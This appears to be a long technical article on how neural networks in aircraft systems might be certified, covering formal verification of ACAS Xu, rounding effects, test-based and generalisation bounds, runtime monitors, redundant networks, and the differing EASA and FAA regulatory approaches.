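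| | 2021, horizontal | 2026, horizontal | 2026, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that the network gets right | 95.4% to 95.8% | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the network or networks | 122 to 218 MB | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 39 to 162 kB | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Agreement with the table holds for | Every point in continuous boxes | Grid points | Grid points |

In 2021, the researchers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes. They used verification tools, including Reluplex, to try to prove that the network agreed with the table for every input inside a box, and they listed any box without a proof. They did this only for fixed speeds and for the moment when vertical separation is lost. Christensen and colleagues covered more situations but ran the network only at the grid points, which requires no proof tool. During flight, their system therefore has to round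 each measurement to the nearest grid point before it consults the list or the network. The guarantee still holds, but the advice between grid points depends on the rounding.

The study compares its systems with the 4 GiB or more that a table for ACAS X would need, and reports reductions of almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system and slightly more than one for the vertical. This comparison favors the study's systems, because the simplified tables are far smaller than 4 GiB, with about 2.2 million grid points in the horizontal table and 36.5 million in the vertical. Stored as plain lists with one byte of advice per point, they would take up about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, in each case less than the corresponding safety net. Denser storage could shrink the vertical safety net to an estimated 20 MiB. Compression may be more useful at full scale, where ACAS Xu would have roughly 1.2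 billion states in each part of the system, but the study did not build a safety net of that size.

A safety net is, however, unusually strong evidence. EASA asks applicants for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a model may do on new data. Here no data are new, because the developers have checked every input the network will ever receive. The method works because a complete table of correct answers already exists.

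### Properties that nobody can write down

Most tasks have no such table. Nobody can define a pedestrian or a red railway signal in terms of pixels, so an engineer cannot formally state, let alone prove, that a car's network detects pedestrians.

An engineer can prove that a neural network's answer for one photograph of a pedestrian stays the same when the pixels change slightly. Katz and colleagues proved properties of this kind for ACAS Xu. Such proofs are popular because they don't require a definition of a pedestrian. But if the pedestrian raises an arm, the pixels change by far more than the proof covers. If the network misses the pedestrian in the original photograph, the same kind of proof can show that it also misses the pedestrian in all the slightly changed versions.

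Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, sees about the same limit. He thinks developers may be able to show that simple networks, like those for ACAS Xu, have no unintended functions, and he suggests a route to certification up to level A for networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs. He considers vision the hardest case because the networks are large and their requirements are hard to state. Even simple networks can behave unexpectedly. When Cofer and his colleagues examined a Boeing collision avoidance network with a tool called Marabou, they found that the aircraft failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

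### Rounding and the move to the aircraft

A proof about a neural network usually treats the network's weights and sums as exact numbers, but computers round them, so the order of addition can change the result. In arithmetic with three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A network adds thousands of numbers, and different computers may add them in different orders.

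Rounding also affects the proof tools. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, with checks to keep the error small, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks do not guarantee soundness. Its results would therefore need further justification to count as formal analysis under DO-333, by the definition Brown and colleagues give. The competition has had similar trouble because its earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance. One tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both could be right under the rules. In 2026, a counterexample had to satisfy the original specification exactly before it could overrule another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that cases very close to a boundary may still depend on the software that runs the network.

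The network then has to move from the computer that trained it to one that flies. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a way to check that it still does the same job. The underlying inequality is simple:

error of the deployed model ≤ error of the trained model + difference between the two models

If the largest permitted error is 1.0 and the trained model's largest error is 0.55, deployment may add less than 0.45 to that error. Similar margins were derived for other measures of quality, and the strictest was used. For a network that estimates an aircraft's weight, the strictest margin was 0.008. A version with 32-bit numbers on an avionics processor differed from the original by at most 0.0000007, so it passed. A version in bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, differed by 0.02 and failed, as did versions with 10-bit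 and 12-bit integers.

This method could in principle extend a proof to the network deployed on the aircraft. If the proof shows that a score always clears its threshold by at least 0.01, and deployment always changes the score by less than 0.01, the property still holds. But Valot and colleagues measured the differences on test data (4,288 samples for the weight estimator) and left a proof for all inputs to future work, so a proof that uses their measurements still depends partly on testing.

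A stricter approach is to require identical outputs. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, applied this requirement to nine builds of a network on two avionics processors, assuming a level C function. Eight builds reproduced the trained model's output exactly on the test data. The ninth differed because it used an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step, rounding once instead of twice. A stricter compiler setting removed the difference. They also passed ranges through the layers, as in the two-unit example, to show that no intermediate value could exceed the limits of its number format. This property is modest, but engineers can state it precisely for any network, including one that processes images.

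### Proof without understanding

For a network with a complete specification, a proof can replace much of what reviewers get from readable code. If a safety net matches the table at every grid point, it has no unintended function at those points, whatever its weights. Reviewers still have to understand the table, or at least the model of aircraft encounters and the scoring rules that produced it. If MCAS had been a network, a proof that it met its specification would not have exposed its reliance on one sensor as a flaw, because that reliance was part of the specification.

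The case is much weaker when the specification is incomplete. A network could satisfy all ten ACAS Xu properties and still command an unnecessary turn in an encounter that none of them covers. Ordinary code has the same problem, because formal methods can't detect every missing requirement, as Moy and Ledinot note. DO-333 addresses this partly through a check of which outputs depend on which inputs and a review for unexplained code, both of which rely on a readable program.

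One of those checks has a counterpart for small networks. An engineer can take two copies of the altitude network, give them the same deviation but different gear positions, and have a tool search for a case where only one copy sounds the alert. If the tool proves that there is none, the gear has no effect on the alert, however the weights are arranged. The 2026 competition introduced a specification language that can express properties involving more than one copy of a network. But two copies have twice as many units as one, and Katz and colleagues managed a similar two-copy proof only for small networks. The engineer must also be able to name the input, so the method can't be used for objects in a camera image.

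Understanding also matters when a proof fails. The 35 violations of property 2 each showed that a network could rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice for a distant, slow intruder. Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. Reluplex could find the violations, but someone who knew how the system was meant to behave had to decide whether they were faults.

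## Statistical tests, runtime monitors and redundant networks

When a proof isn't feasible, a team can measure how often the network is wrong without explaining how it works. The team can also add a simpler component that limits the damage from its errors, or run a second network and compare the answers.

### What a clean test shows

A *held-out test set* is a collection of labelled examples that the team does not use in training. The network's error rate on them is therefore a fair estimate of its error rate on similar examples in service.

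Suppose a network reads 10,000 independently collected images of airport signs without a mistake. The 3/n rule works for images as it does for hours, so the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the network misreads fewer than about 3 images in 10,000. A camera that takes 10 pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, which gives:

0.0003 × 36,000 ≈ 11 wrong images per hour

A major failure condition, which corresponds to level C, may occur at most once in 100,000 hours. If every image the network got wrong counted as such a failure, the team would need about 11 billion error-free images to show that the network met this limit.

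This conversion treats each frame as an independent trial, but errors in successive frames are related. If low sun hides a sign in one frame, it will still hide the sign a tenth of a second later. Eleven wrong images may therefore be one sign misread for about a second, and the number of separate failures could be much lower than 11 an hour. For the same reason, accepting a sign only after five frames in a row agree, as the altitude alert waits for five readings, would not prevent these errors. If errors were independent, the probability of five wrong frames in a row would be 0.0003⁵, or about two in a billion billion, but glare that lasts a second makes all five frames wrong together.

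Dependence also weakens the test itself. Ten thousand consecutive frames amount to less than 17 minutes of video. If neighbouring frames have a correlation of r, which fades steadily with distance, a rough guide to the number of independent images they are worth is:

n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

With r = 0.99, the 10,000 frames are equivalent to about 50 independent images, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 6 in 100.

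It makes more sense to count signs. If the network reads 10,000 *different* signs without a mistake, the upper bound on its error rate is 3 in 10,000 signs. An aircraft that passes 20 signs an hour would misread at most one in about 170 hours. That rate might be good enough for a pilot's aid, but it is about 600 times the rate allowed for a major failure.

The test images must also be independent of development. EASA wants the test set to share no data point with the training data, and ideally to consist of real data, with synthetic examples where appropriate. It also warns that a team may need a new test set if it changes the data or the training after seeing the test results. If a team tries 100 networks on the same 10,000 images, for instance, and keeps one that made no errors, that result may be due to luck. Allowing for this raises the bound from 3 to 7.6 in 10,000. No such simple correction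 exists if the team studies the individual failures and retrains to remove them.

A test set gives an estimate of the network's error rate, which conventional tests don't provide. Like tests written from requirements, however, it confirms the intended behaviour but is poor at finding unintended functions. Suppose the network misreads signs that have a certain pattern of dirt, and the pattern appears in one image in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 images has only about a 10% chance of including it. In ordinary code, a reviewer could find a line that reacted to dirt without needing an image of a dirty sign.

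### Generalisation bounds

EASA asks for more than a test result. One of its objectives is that the applicant should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The *generalisation gap* is the difference between a model's error on the data it learned from and its error in service. Nobody can measure the error in service beforehand, so a bound is a statement of probability:

P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate, and δ is the accepted chance that the statement is wrong. The probability is over the training sets the team might have collected.

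EASA gives an example based on work that Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1971:

gap < √[ (d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ]

Here n is the number of training examples, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of model is. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples for which the model can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers when its adjustable numbers are changed. For example, an alert that turns on when a deviation exceeds an adjustable threshold has a VC dimension of 1. Some threshold turns it on for any single deviation and another turns it off, but no threshold turns it on for 200 feet and off for 400 feet.

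With δ at 5%, the formula gives these results:

| VC dimension | Largest gap with 10,000 training examples | Examples needed for a gap of 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 percentage points | about 160,000 |
| 209 | 31 percentage points | about 26 million |
| 2,000 | 68 percentage points | about 250 million |

The middle row uses the number of weights and constants in the altitude network with 16 middle units in place of its VC dimension, which may well be higher. For a network with millions of weights, the formula is useless with any realistic amount of data.

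The bound is loose because it has to hold for every network that training could have produced, including one that memorised the examples. A bound from a test set has to hold for only one network, which the team fixed before the test. With 10,000 independent test images, a standard bound of this kind is about 1.2 percentage points, regardless of the network's size. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are often too loose to use and says that applicants can obtain bounds from testing in the meantime. However, test-based bounds require a large test set in addition to the training data.

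Both kinds of bound assume that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in service. Much of the safety argument depends on this assumption, and the formula provides no way to check it.

### What the MLEAP project found

To find practical ways of meeting such objectives, EASA commissioned a two-year project called MLEAP from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The project's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), describes how the team tested published bounds, starting with an easy task. Six networks, each with between 0.6 million and 22 million adjustable numbers, learned from 60,000 training images to sort small pictures of clothing into ten classes.

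The team measured error by *cross-entropy loss*, which is low when a network gives a high probability to the right class. A network that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of 2.3. For properly trained networks, the measured gap was at most 0.4. The team calculated bounds on the gap of 1.2 to 147 after training, and as high as 62,218 before training. Even the tightest bound, 1.2, would allow a network with a loss of 0.3 in training to reach 1.5 in service, more than halfway to 2.3.

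The bounds were not much help in choosing a design either. Among the networks without image filters, they favoured the smallest, which had five layers, but the team's trials of different training settings pointed to one with eleven.

Under a companion objective, the applicant must verify the bound on test data. A loose bound passes this check easily, since a gap of 0.4 is far below a bound of 147. The project's work on speech involved a model that Airbus had built from recordings at French airports to transcribe radio calls between pilots and air traffic controllers. On similar recordings it got 11.43% of the words wrong, close to its target of 10%. On a public collection from other airports, with other accents, place names and recording equipment, it got 91.05% wrong. The bounds were so loose that the team could still count them as verified for this model. An applicant could therefore meet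 both objectives with a system that fails at other airports.

A tighter bound would not have prevented this, because the other recordings came from a different distribution, which the bound does not cover. Testing on a second collection exposed the problem at once. Two larger speech models, after further training on the Airbus recordings, had error rates of about 15% on those recordings and 29% to 30% on the public collection. They were more robust to the change, but neither met the target.

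In *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report precise bounds for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks. At the project's closing conference, EASA (2024) added the condition that small networks need a large volume of data. Engineers can already attempt a proof or build a safety net for roughly these same networks, so the bounds seem to work best for the networks that also have the best alternatives.

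### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

If a network's test results hold only for inputs like those in the test set, a separate component could check whether each new input resembles them before anyone relies on the network's output. Engineers call this *out-of-distribution detection*. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on unseen data.

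Such a detector is fairly easy to test. EASA describes a check in which the detector should give a high probability to datasets from the intended distribution and a low one to datasets from outside it. The team doesn't have to label the images with the right answers, only to know which dataset each one came from. But someone still has to choose the unfamiliar examples, and a team that forgot about dirt when it collected the training data may forget it again.

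False alarms limit how strict a detector can be in practice. A detector that wrongly rejects 1% of familiar frames would reject 360 an hour at 10 frames a second. Making it more tolerant reduces false alarms but lets through more of the inputs it is supposed to stop.

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel suggest building a detector by recording each neuron's range of outputs on normal inputs and treating any output outside that range as a sign of abnormal conditions. They say the method needs further evaluation. The two-unit altitude network shows one way it can fail.

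Suppose the team records the ranges on flights with the landing gear up and deviations of up to 1,000 feet. Both units then stay between 0 and 7. At 1,500 feet too high, unit 1 rises to 12 and the detector correctly reports an unfamiliar input. At 400 feet too high with the gear down, both units output 0, which is within their ranges, so the detector reports nothing even though the alert wrongly stays silent. A direct check on the inputs would catch this, because the gear was up in every recorded flight. Engineers can't list such checks in advance for a camera image.

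A detector also can't help when the network is wrong about a familiar input. The Airbus speech model confused words that sound alike, including common ones such as "there" and "they're".

Conventional software uses range checks to keep a program within the conditions for which engineers tested it. Detecting unfamiliar inputs extends that protection to images and sound, but it is less reliable and doesn't establish that the network's answer is right.

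### A simple checker that can take over

A runtime monitor checks what the system does without examining how the network reached its answer. The standard ASTM F3269 describes a version of this design for aircraft, known as run-time assurance. A complex function, which may be a neural network, normally controls the aircraft. A monitor compares the aircraft's state with fixed limits, and if the aircraft is about to exceed one, a switch transfers control to a simple recovery function. Engineers develop the monitor, the switch and the recovery function by conventional methods, to the assurance level required for the hazard, so the network can have a lower one.

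Take an invented network that steers a taxiing aircraft by following the centreline in a camera image. Its wheels leave the pavement if the aircraft strays more than 18 metres sideways. The monitor uses satellite positioning, which owes nothing to the camera, and the recovery function applies the brakes. Assume that the aircraft moves at 10 metres a second, never points more than 20 degrees away from the centreline, takes half a second to react and slows by 2 metres per second every second. The monitor has to allow for:

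- sideways drift before the brakes act: 10 × sin 20° × 0.5 ≈ 1.7 metres
- sideways drift while braking: 10² / (2 × 2) × sin 20° ≈ 8.6 metres
- error in the measured position: 2 metres

These add up to 12.3 metres, so the monitor must take over when the aircraft is 5.7 metres off the centreline. A reviewer can check every number in that calculation, and a programmer can trace the limit to a requirement. The team would also have to enforce the 20-degree assumption, perhaps with a second limit on heading.

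This design works even against unintended functions that nobody suspects. If a shadow across the taxiway makes the network turn sharply left, the monitor stops the aircraft, even if nobody ever thought of shadows. In terms of the FAA's overarching properties, the monitor supports the claim that unintended behaviour has no unacceptable effect on safety. Of the methods that leave a network unexplained, the monitor is probably the best replacement for the search for unexplained code.

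A runtime monitor doesn't show that the network does its job. A network that wandered 6 metres off the centreline every minute would be useless, even if the monitor kept the aircraft safe. Each takeover by the monitor can also create a hazard, since an aircraft that stops on a runway may be in the way of one that is landing. The safety engineers therefore still need to test the network to find out how often the monitor will act.

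A monitor like this needs a way to measure the danger without relying on the network, and a safe state that the system can reach in time. Often one of these is missing. To check that a network has read a sign correctly, the monitor would have to read the sign itself. Without reading it, the monitor could reject an implausible answer, such as a sign far larger in the image than any real one would appear, but couldn't distinguish an instruction to stop from a direction to the terminal. A stored map of the airport would help with permanent signs but not temporary ones, and a good enough map might make the network unnecessary.

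A network's output is hardest to check when the network detects nothing. A checker would have to be able to detect people itself to identify that the network had missed a person on a railway line.

### Two networks reading one sign

If a team has no simple checker, it can use a second network. Dmitriev and colleagues did this in the camera-based runway sign classifier discussed earlier. In its least critical form, the system only informs the pilot, and its failure would have minor effects (level D). A more critical form warns the crew or brakes automatically if the aircraft is about to do something hazardous, such as cross a holding position without the controller's approval (level C). A form that guided a fully autonomous aircraft would be level A or B.

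Dmitriev and colleagues had first built a level D version with one network. They used 500 flight-simulator images, 30% of them for testing, and about 50 real frames from online videos of taxiing aircraft. The network found more than 99% of the signs in the combined test images, above the required 95%.

With about 200 test images, even a perfect score would show only that the error rate was below 1.5%. The team reviewed the failures on the test images, corrected the data and retrained until the network passed, then used the real images for further training. This was reasonable for a proof of concept, but an applicant who worked this way might well need a new test set under EASA's guidance.

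For level C, the team added a second network and made it as different as it could:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one step | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions, then classifies them |
| Layers in the main image-processing part | 19 | 50 |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of the simulated images | FlightGear | X-Plane |
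| Average precision on test images | Above 99%, in the earlier study | 100% |

Different people developed the two networks. Each network sends a sign class and a rectangle around the sign to a comparator, which is ordinary software. If the classes match and the rectangles overlap enough, the comparator passes on the first network's answer. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid.

The team measured overlap by dividing the area the rectangles share by the total area they cover. The average on simulated test images was 0.66. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.54, which is impossible for values between 0 and 1; the team's fitted curve implies about 0.15. The team set the threshold at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. About 2% of images fall below that threshold, according to the fitted curve.

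This test is lenient, since two rectangles of equal size pass even if they share slightly less than half their area. The team also based the threshold on how often it wanted an output, not on how wrong an output could be before it became dangerous.

The certification argument depends on using two dissimilar networks and a comparator. Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 objectives that level C adds to level D. They met 14 directly, covered 4 by testing the model instead of the final code, and used the two-network architecture to justify the other 5. Those 5 include tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones, identifying derived low-level requirements, and structural coverage, which a trained network can't meaningfully meet. In this architecture, each network on its own needs only level D, where most of the 5 don't apply.

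The approach is natural, since aviation accepts this kind of trade for conventional systems. But the second network has to make up for all the missing evidence about the first, which it can do only if the two rarely make the same mistake.

### When both networks are wrong

Suppose each network is wrong on a fraction p of images, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The probability that both are wrong on the same image is:

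p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 1% and independent errors, this is 0.01%, or one image in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 0.31%. For 10,000 images, the comparator would see the following:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks right | 9,801 | 9,831 |
| One network wrong, so the comparator can withhold the output | 198 | 138 |
| Both networks wrong | 1 | 31 |

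The networks in the correlated pair are wrong together 31 times as often, but they also agree more often, so the system is available more of the time. High availability is therefore not evidence that the networks are independent, and may be weak evidence that they are correlated.

More accurate networks don't solve the problem. If each network is wrong on one image in 1,000, both would be wrong on one image in a million if their errors were independent, but on about 300 in a million if their errors had a correlation (ρ) of 0.3. When errors are rare, adding the second network reduces the error rate by a factor of roughly 1/ρ, here about three, however accurate both networks are.

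Two networks' errors can have a correlation of 0.3 even if the teams didn't copy from each other. For example, about 3.3% of images might be hard, perhaps because of fog, and each network might misread about 31% of the hard images and none of the others. Among the hard images, the two networks' errors are independent. Overall, each network is wrong about 1% of the time and both are wrong about 0.31% of the time, because the same images are hard for both. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment also seem to have found the same parts of the problem hard.

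Several features of the runway sign classifier could cause its two networks to make the same errors. Both networks receive images from the same camera, so a smear on the lens affects both. Their datasets came from different simulators but followed the same list of airports, weather conditions and distances, so anything missing from the list could be missing from both. The comparator's check on the sign class may also be weak. The original network sorted signs into only two classes, mandatory instructions and information, so if both networks choose the wrong class, they necessarily agree.

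None of this shows that the classifier's errors are correlated. Dmitriev and colleagues report how much the rectangles overlap, but not how often both networks were wrong on the same image, and their test set was probably too small to show whether the errors are correlated. If the networks failed together on 0.31% of images, a test with 150 independent images would still have a 63% chance of showing no joint failures.

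Redundancy serves one purpose of conventional evidence by acting much like an independent review, with the same risk that the checker repeats the original mistake. Unlike a reviewer, the second network can't give reasons. When the two networks' outputs differ, the comparator can withhold the answer, but engineers still don't know which network was wrong or what in the input led to the error.

An applicant could at least measure joint failures directly by running both networks on the same labelled images from real airports and counting the images that both get wrong. If each network had a 1% error rate and they failed independently, both would be wrong on one image in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is below that, the applicant would need about 30,000 independent images with no joint failures.

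## What aviation regulators accept

An applicant who collected those 30,000 images would still have to persuade an authority that they were the right kind of evidence. EASA, the European authority, has approached this problem by writing general guidance first and then applying it to products. The FAA, its American counterpart, works out criteria with one company at a time and intends to generalise later. Bezzecchi and colleagues, whose employers build aircraft and avionics on both sides of the Atlantic, call these approaches "top-down" and "bottom-up".

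### Learning assurance and the W

EASA's 2024 concept paper extends development assurance with *learning assurance*. Its definition closely follows that of development assurance but refers to errors in "a data-driven learning process". The finished model must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and work well enough on new data and under small disturbances.

"Error" covers less in a learning process than it does in code. A wrong label and a test image accidentally included in the training set are both errors that someone can find and correct. But a network can misread a dirty sign even when everyone did their work properly, because it was trained on only a sample of signs. No step then contains a mistake to correct, so EASA needs the second part of the definition and the generalisation objectives that go with it.

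Engineers usually draw a conventional project as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through design to code. The right arm runs up through the tests, each of which checks the product against the matching stage on the left. A network leaves a gap near the bottom, where the low-level requirements would be. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which turns the drawing into a W. If the altitude alert were a network, the team would work through it roughly like this:

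| Step | Work on the altitude alert | Nearest conventional step |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the learned part | State the inputs, the operating conditions and how often the alert must be right | High-level requirements |
| Data management | Collect and label flight data with the landing gear up and down, and set some aside for testing | None |
| Training | Choose the layout, train the network and freeze the weights | Low-level design |
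| Verification of the model | Run the frozen network on the data set aside | Review of the low-level design |
| Implementation | Turn the network into code for the aircraft's computer | Coding |
| Verification of the implementation | Show that the code behaves like the trained network, then test it against the requirements | Tests of the finished program |

The team verifies the network twice because the version that flies differs from the one that passed after training. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that an approval doesn't automatically remain valid after a move to a different processor. The applicant has to work out which objectives the change affects and meet those again.

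The second half of the W is close to existing practice. In the first half, the team goes from data to finished weights in a single step that no reviewer can follow, with checks in the steps before and after it.

### EASA's ceiling

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they do on their own. A Level 1 system helps a person gather information, analyse it or make decisions. A Level 2 system acts automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system may act with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA's first concept paper, in 2021, covered Level 1, and the 2024 issue added Level 2.

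These levels are separate from design assurance levels (DALs), which depend on the harm a failure could cause. A display that guides a pilot to the runway in fog is Level 1 because the pilot does the flying, but its software might need DAL A or B if misleading guidance could bring the aircraft down short of the runway. A Level 3 system that dims the cabin lights by itself might be DAL E.

The ceiling applies to the second scale. EASA decided to exclude networks with level A or B items at first, and to accept only those that developers train in advance on labelled examples. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute these restrictions to limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques.

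An *item* is an individual piece of hardware or software. Aviation assigns one level to a function and another to each item that helps perform it, according to The Air Current's glossary of certification terms. A network could therefore still contribute to a more critical function if a conventional monitor did the critical work, as in the taxiing example. But Bezzecchi and colleagues say EASA won't lower a network's level just because it is part of a larger system.

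That seems to be a problem for the runway sign classifier, in which Dmitriev and colleagues combine two level D networks and a comparator to reach level C. They could answer that the reduction comes from having two dissimilar networks, but an applicant would have to make that case to EASA.

The ceiling still appears to be in place. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026. Its announcement lists Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (programs that reason with explicit rules or knowledge) as additions, but does not mention a higher assurance level. The addition of symbolic AI follows EASA's observation in the 2024 issue that aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based methods.

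### From guidance to rules in Europe

The concept papers are not rules, and EASA warns that following one doesn't guarantee approval. EASA applies them to individual projects through *special conditions*, which add requirements for features that the existing rules did not foresee, and *certification review items*, which record how EASA and the applicant have agreed to handle an issue. EASA reported in 2023 that it was already using special conditions in this way.

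EASA began formal rulemaking on 10 November 2025 with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which responds to the EU's AI Act. The notice proposes detailed specifications that EASA expects to "maintain the current level of safety". Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and that the consultation was to last three months. The requirements are not tied to any particular technology and do not adapt existing regulations, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

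Such general specifications still need to be linked to the rules for particular products and services. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to do this in each area of aviation, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA's outline of the work lists regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers' licences, ground equipment, aerodromes and drone airspace, among others.

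The second proposal had apparently not come out by September 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, described EASA that month as still moving toward domain-specific requirements. In the same week, EASA presented a list of its recent AI work to a conference of aviation authorities, which included the first proposal but not a second. Comments on Proposed Issue 03 closed on 12 August, but EASA was still offering it as a proposed issue in early December, so the 2024 issue is presumably still the main guide for applicants.

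EASA had hoped to approve a first system by now. In *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, Dubois (2024) reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, announced a framework that would make a Level 1 certification possible in 2025. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that several manufacturers had applied, and expected the first formal approvals by the end of the year. EASA's conference paper a year later mentions no such approval and describes AI assistance for aircrew as something the industry is exploring. EASA could have granted an approval without mentioning it there, but that would have been an obvious thing to tell other authorities.

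### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, starts from existing regulations. These require that equipment perform its intended function and that the designer reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level. They don't prescribe a technology, so the FAA sees no need to replace them for networks with frozen weights.

The FAA does, however, call the guidance beneath the regulations inadequate for learned systems. It writes that a network's lower-level requirements are the learned implementation, and Dmitriev and colleagues interpret the weights the same way. The FAA concludes that engineers can trace the code to the network's definition but cannot trace that definition to anything at a higher level.

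Under the FAA's proposed strategy, developers first assure the trained model as a mathematical function, then implement that function in code by traditional methods. For the first step, the FAA is exploring the use of its overarching properties. It considers the largest challenge for AI to be showing that unrequired behaviour is harmless, a property it calls innocuity. Line 5 of the altitude alert raises the same problem.

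The FAA also wants more research on runtime monitors. It asks why designers would use a safe secondary system only as a backup if it can guarantee correct performance. One possible answer is that the backup can do only part of the job. In the taxiing example, brakes can keep an aircraft on the pavement but can't take it to the runway. If a backup could do the whole job, the network would indeed be hard to justify.

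The FAA plans to begin with low-risk uses and work upwards. It also accepts more risk for some aircraft than for others, which makes this plan less restrictive. The FAA suggests that DAL D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. The same failure on an airliner would call for DAL A.

Systems that keep learning in service are a lower priority. A manufacturer may use data from service to retrain a frozen network, but each new version must go through safety assurance again. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), an account of a panel at a business aviation convention, reports that Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation would like a way to update models without full recertification. To do this, the applicant would have to show which of the old evidence still applied to the retrained network.

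For now, the criteria are in *issue papers*, in which the FAA and an applicant record a certification problem and agree on how to resolve it. The roadmap scheduled two draft policy documents for late 2024 and more general papers on particular uses for early 2026. Advisory circulars were to follow, but the roadmap gave no date for them. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts. The AI policies may have come out earlier, or the FAA may still be writing them.

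Research has gone further than the policies. Daedalean, a Swiss company, worked with the FAA on flight tests of a camera-based landing guidance system that uses neural networks, according to Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics*. EASA's 2024 concept paper also includes Daedalean's landing guidance as a worked example. These projects help the authorities decide what to ask for, but they are not approvals. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

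### The cruise-altitude network

The FAA's approach has produced one well-documented agreement, on the Collins Aerospace network that suggests cruising altitudes. The pilot decides whether to follow each suggestion. A bad suggestion might waste fuel or give the pilot a little more work, so the function is classified as DAL D.

Collins picked the network for that reason. Kyle Ford of Collins said on the panel that Evans describes that the network was not a new capability and that "the goal was to test the certification path itself". The company worked with the FAA for more than a year.

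Collins's evidence was a three-part paper on the network's design, data and test results, including how the company had collected and selected the training data and which tools and settings it had used. The FAA recorded the agreed means of compliance in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. The agreement applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that requirements were not relaxed for the network because it was only one component of a larger piece of software.

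An issue paper determines what evidence the regulator will accept. Approval of the equipment is a separate step. Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Evans reports that the network has entered service.

The case was also easy, as Collins intended. In its roadmap, the FAA distinguishes networks that solve equations quickly from those that recognise features in an image or perceive their surroundings. The cruise-altitude network is of the first kind, so engineers can test it against the algorithm it replaces with little effort. If a team compared the two on three million randomly chosen flight conditions and found no unacceptable recommendation, the 3/n rule would put the error rate below about one in a million. To get the same bound for a network that recognises airport signs, people would have to label three million independent images, which is about 25 years of work for one person at a minute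 per image.

Ford told the panel that Collins verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses. DO-178C already works roughly this way at level D. From level C upwards, this approach would mean replacing the standard's objectives for the program's internals.

### The joint standard

Aircraft manufacturers need approval from both the FAA and EASA. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the two authorities demand different evidence, the cost of producing both sets could make neural networks uneconomic. Both authorities accept DO-178C for ordinary software. Since 2019, a committee of SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE has been working on an equivalent for machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

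The draft introduces the *machine learning constituent*, a bounded set of one or more models together with the data processing they need. The team assures this constituent as a unit, following the draft's own version of the W, before applying the ordinary software and hardware standards. The first issue covers only frozen models that learned from labelled examples. The team can't use the standard if the hazard analysis requires a level above DAL C. SAE International and EUROCAE present this limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

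The committee's presentation describes a deployed model as "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, and equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. Together, these statements change what "correct" means. The runway sign network had to find at least 95% of signs, so a version that missed 4% would be correct. In a conventional project, each missed sign would be a failed test that someone had to explain. Here the requirement allows these misses, and the safety engineers have to decide whether the aircraft can tolerate them.

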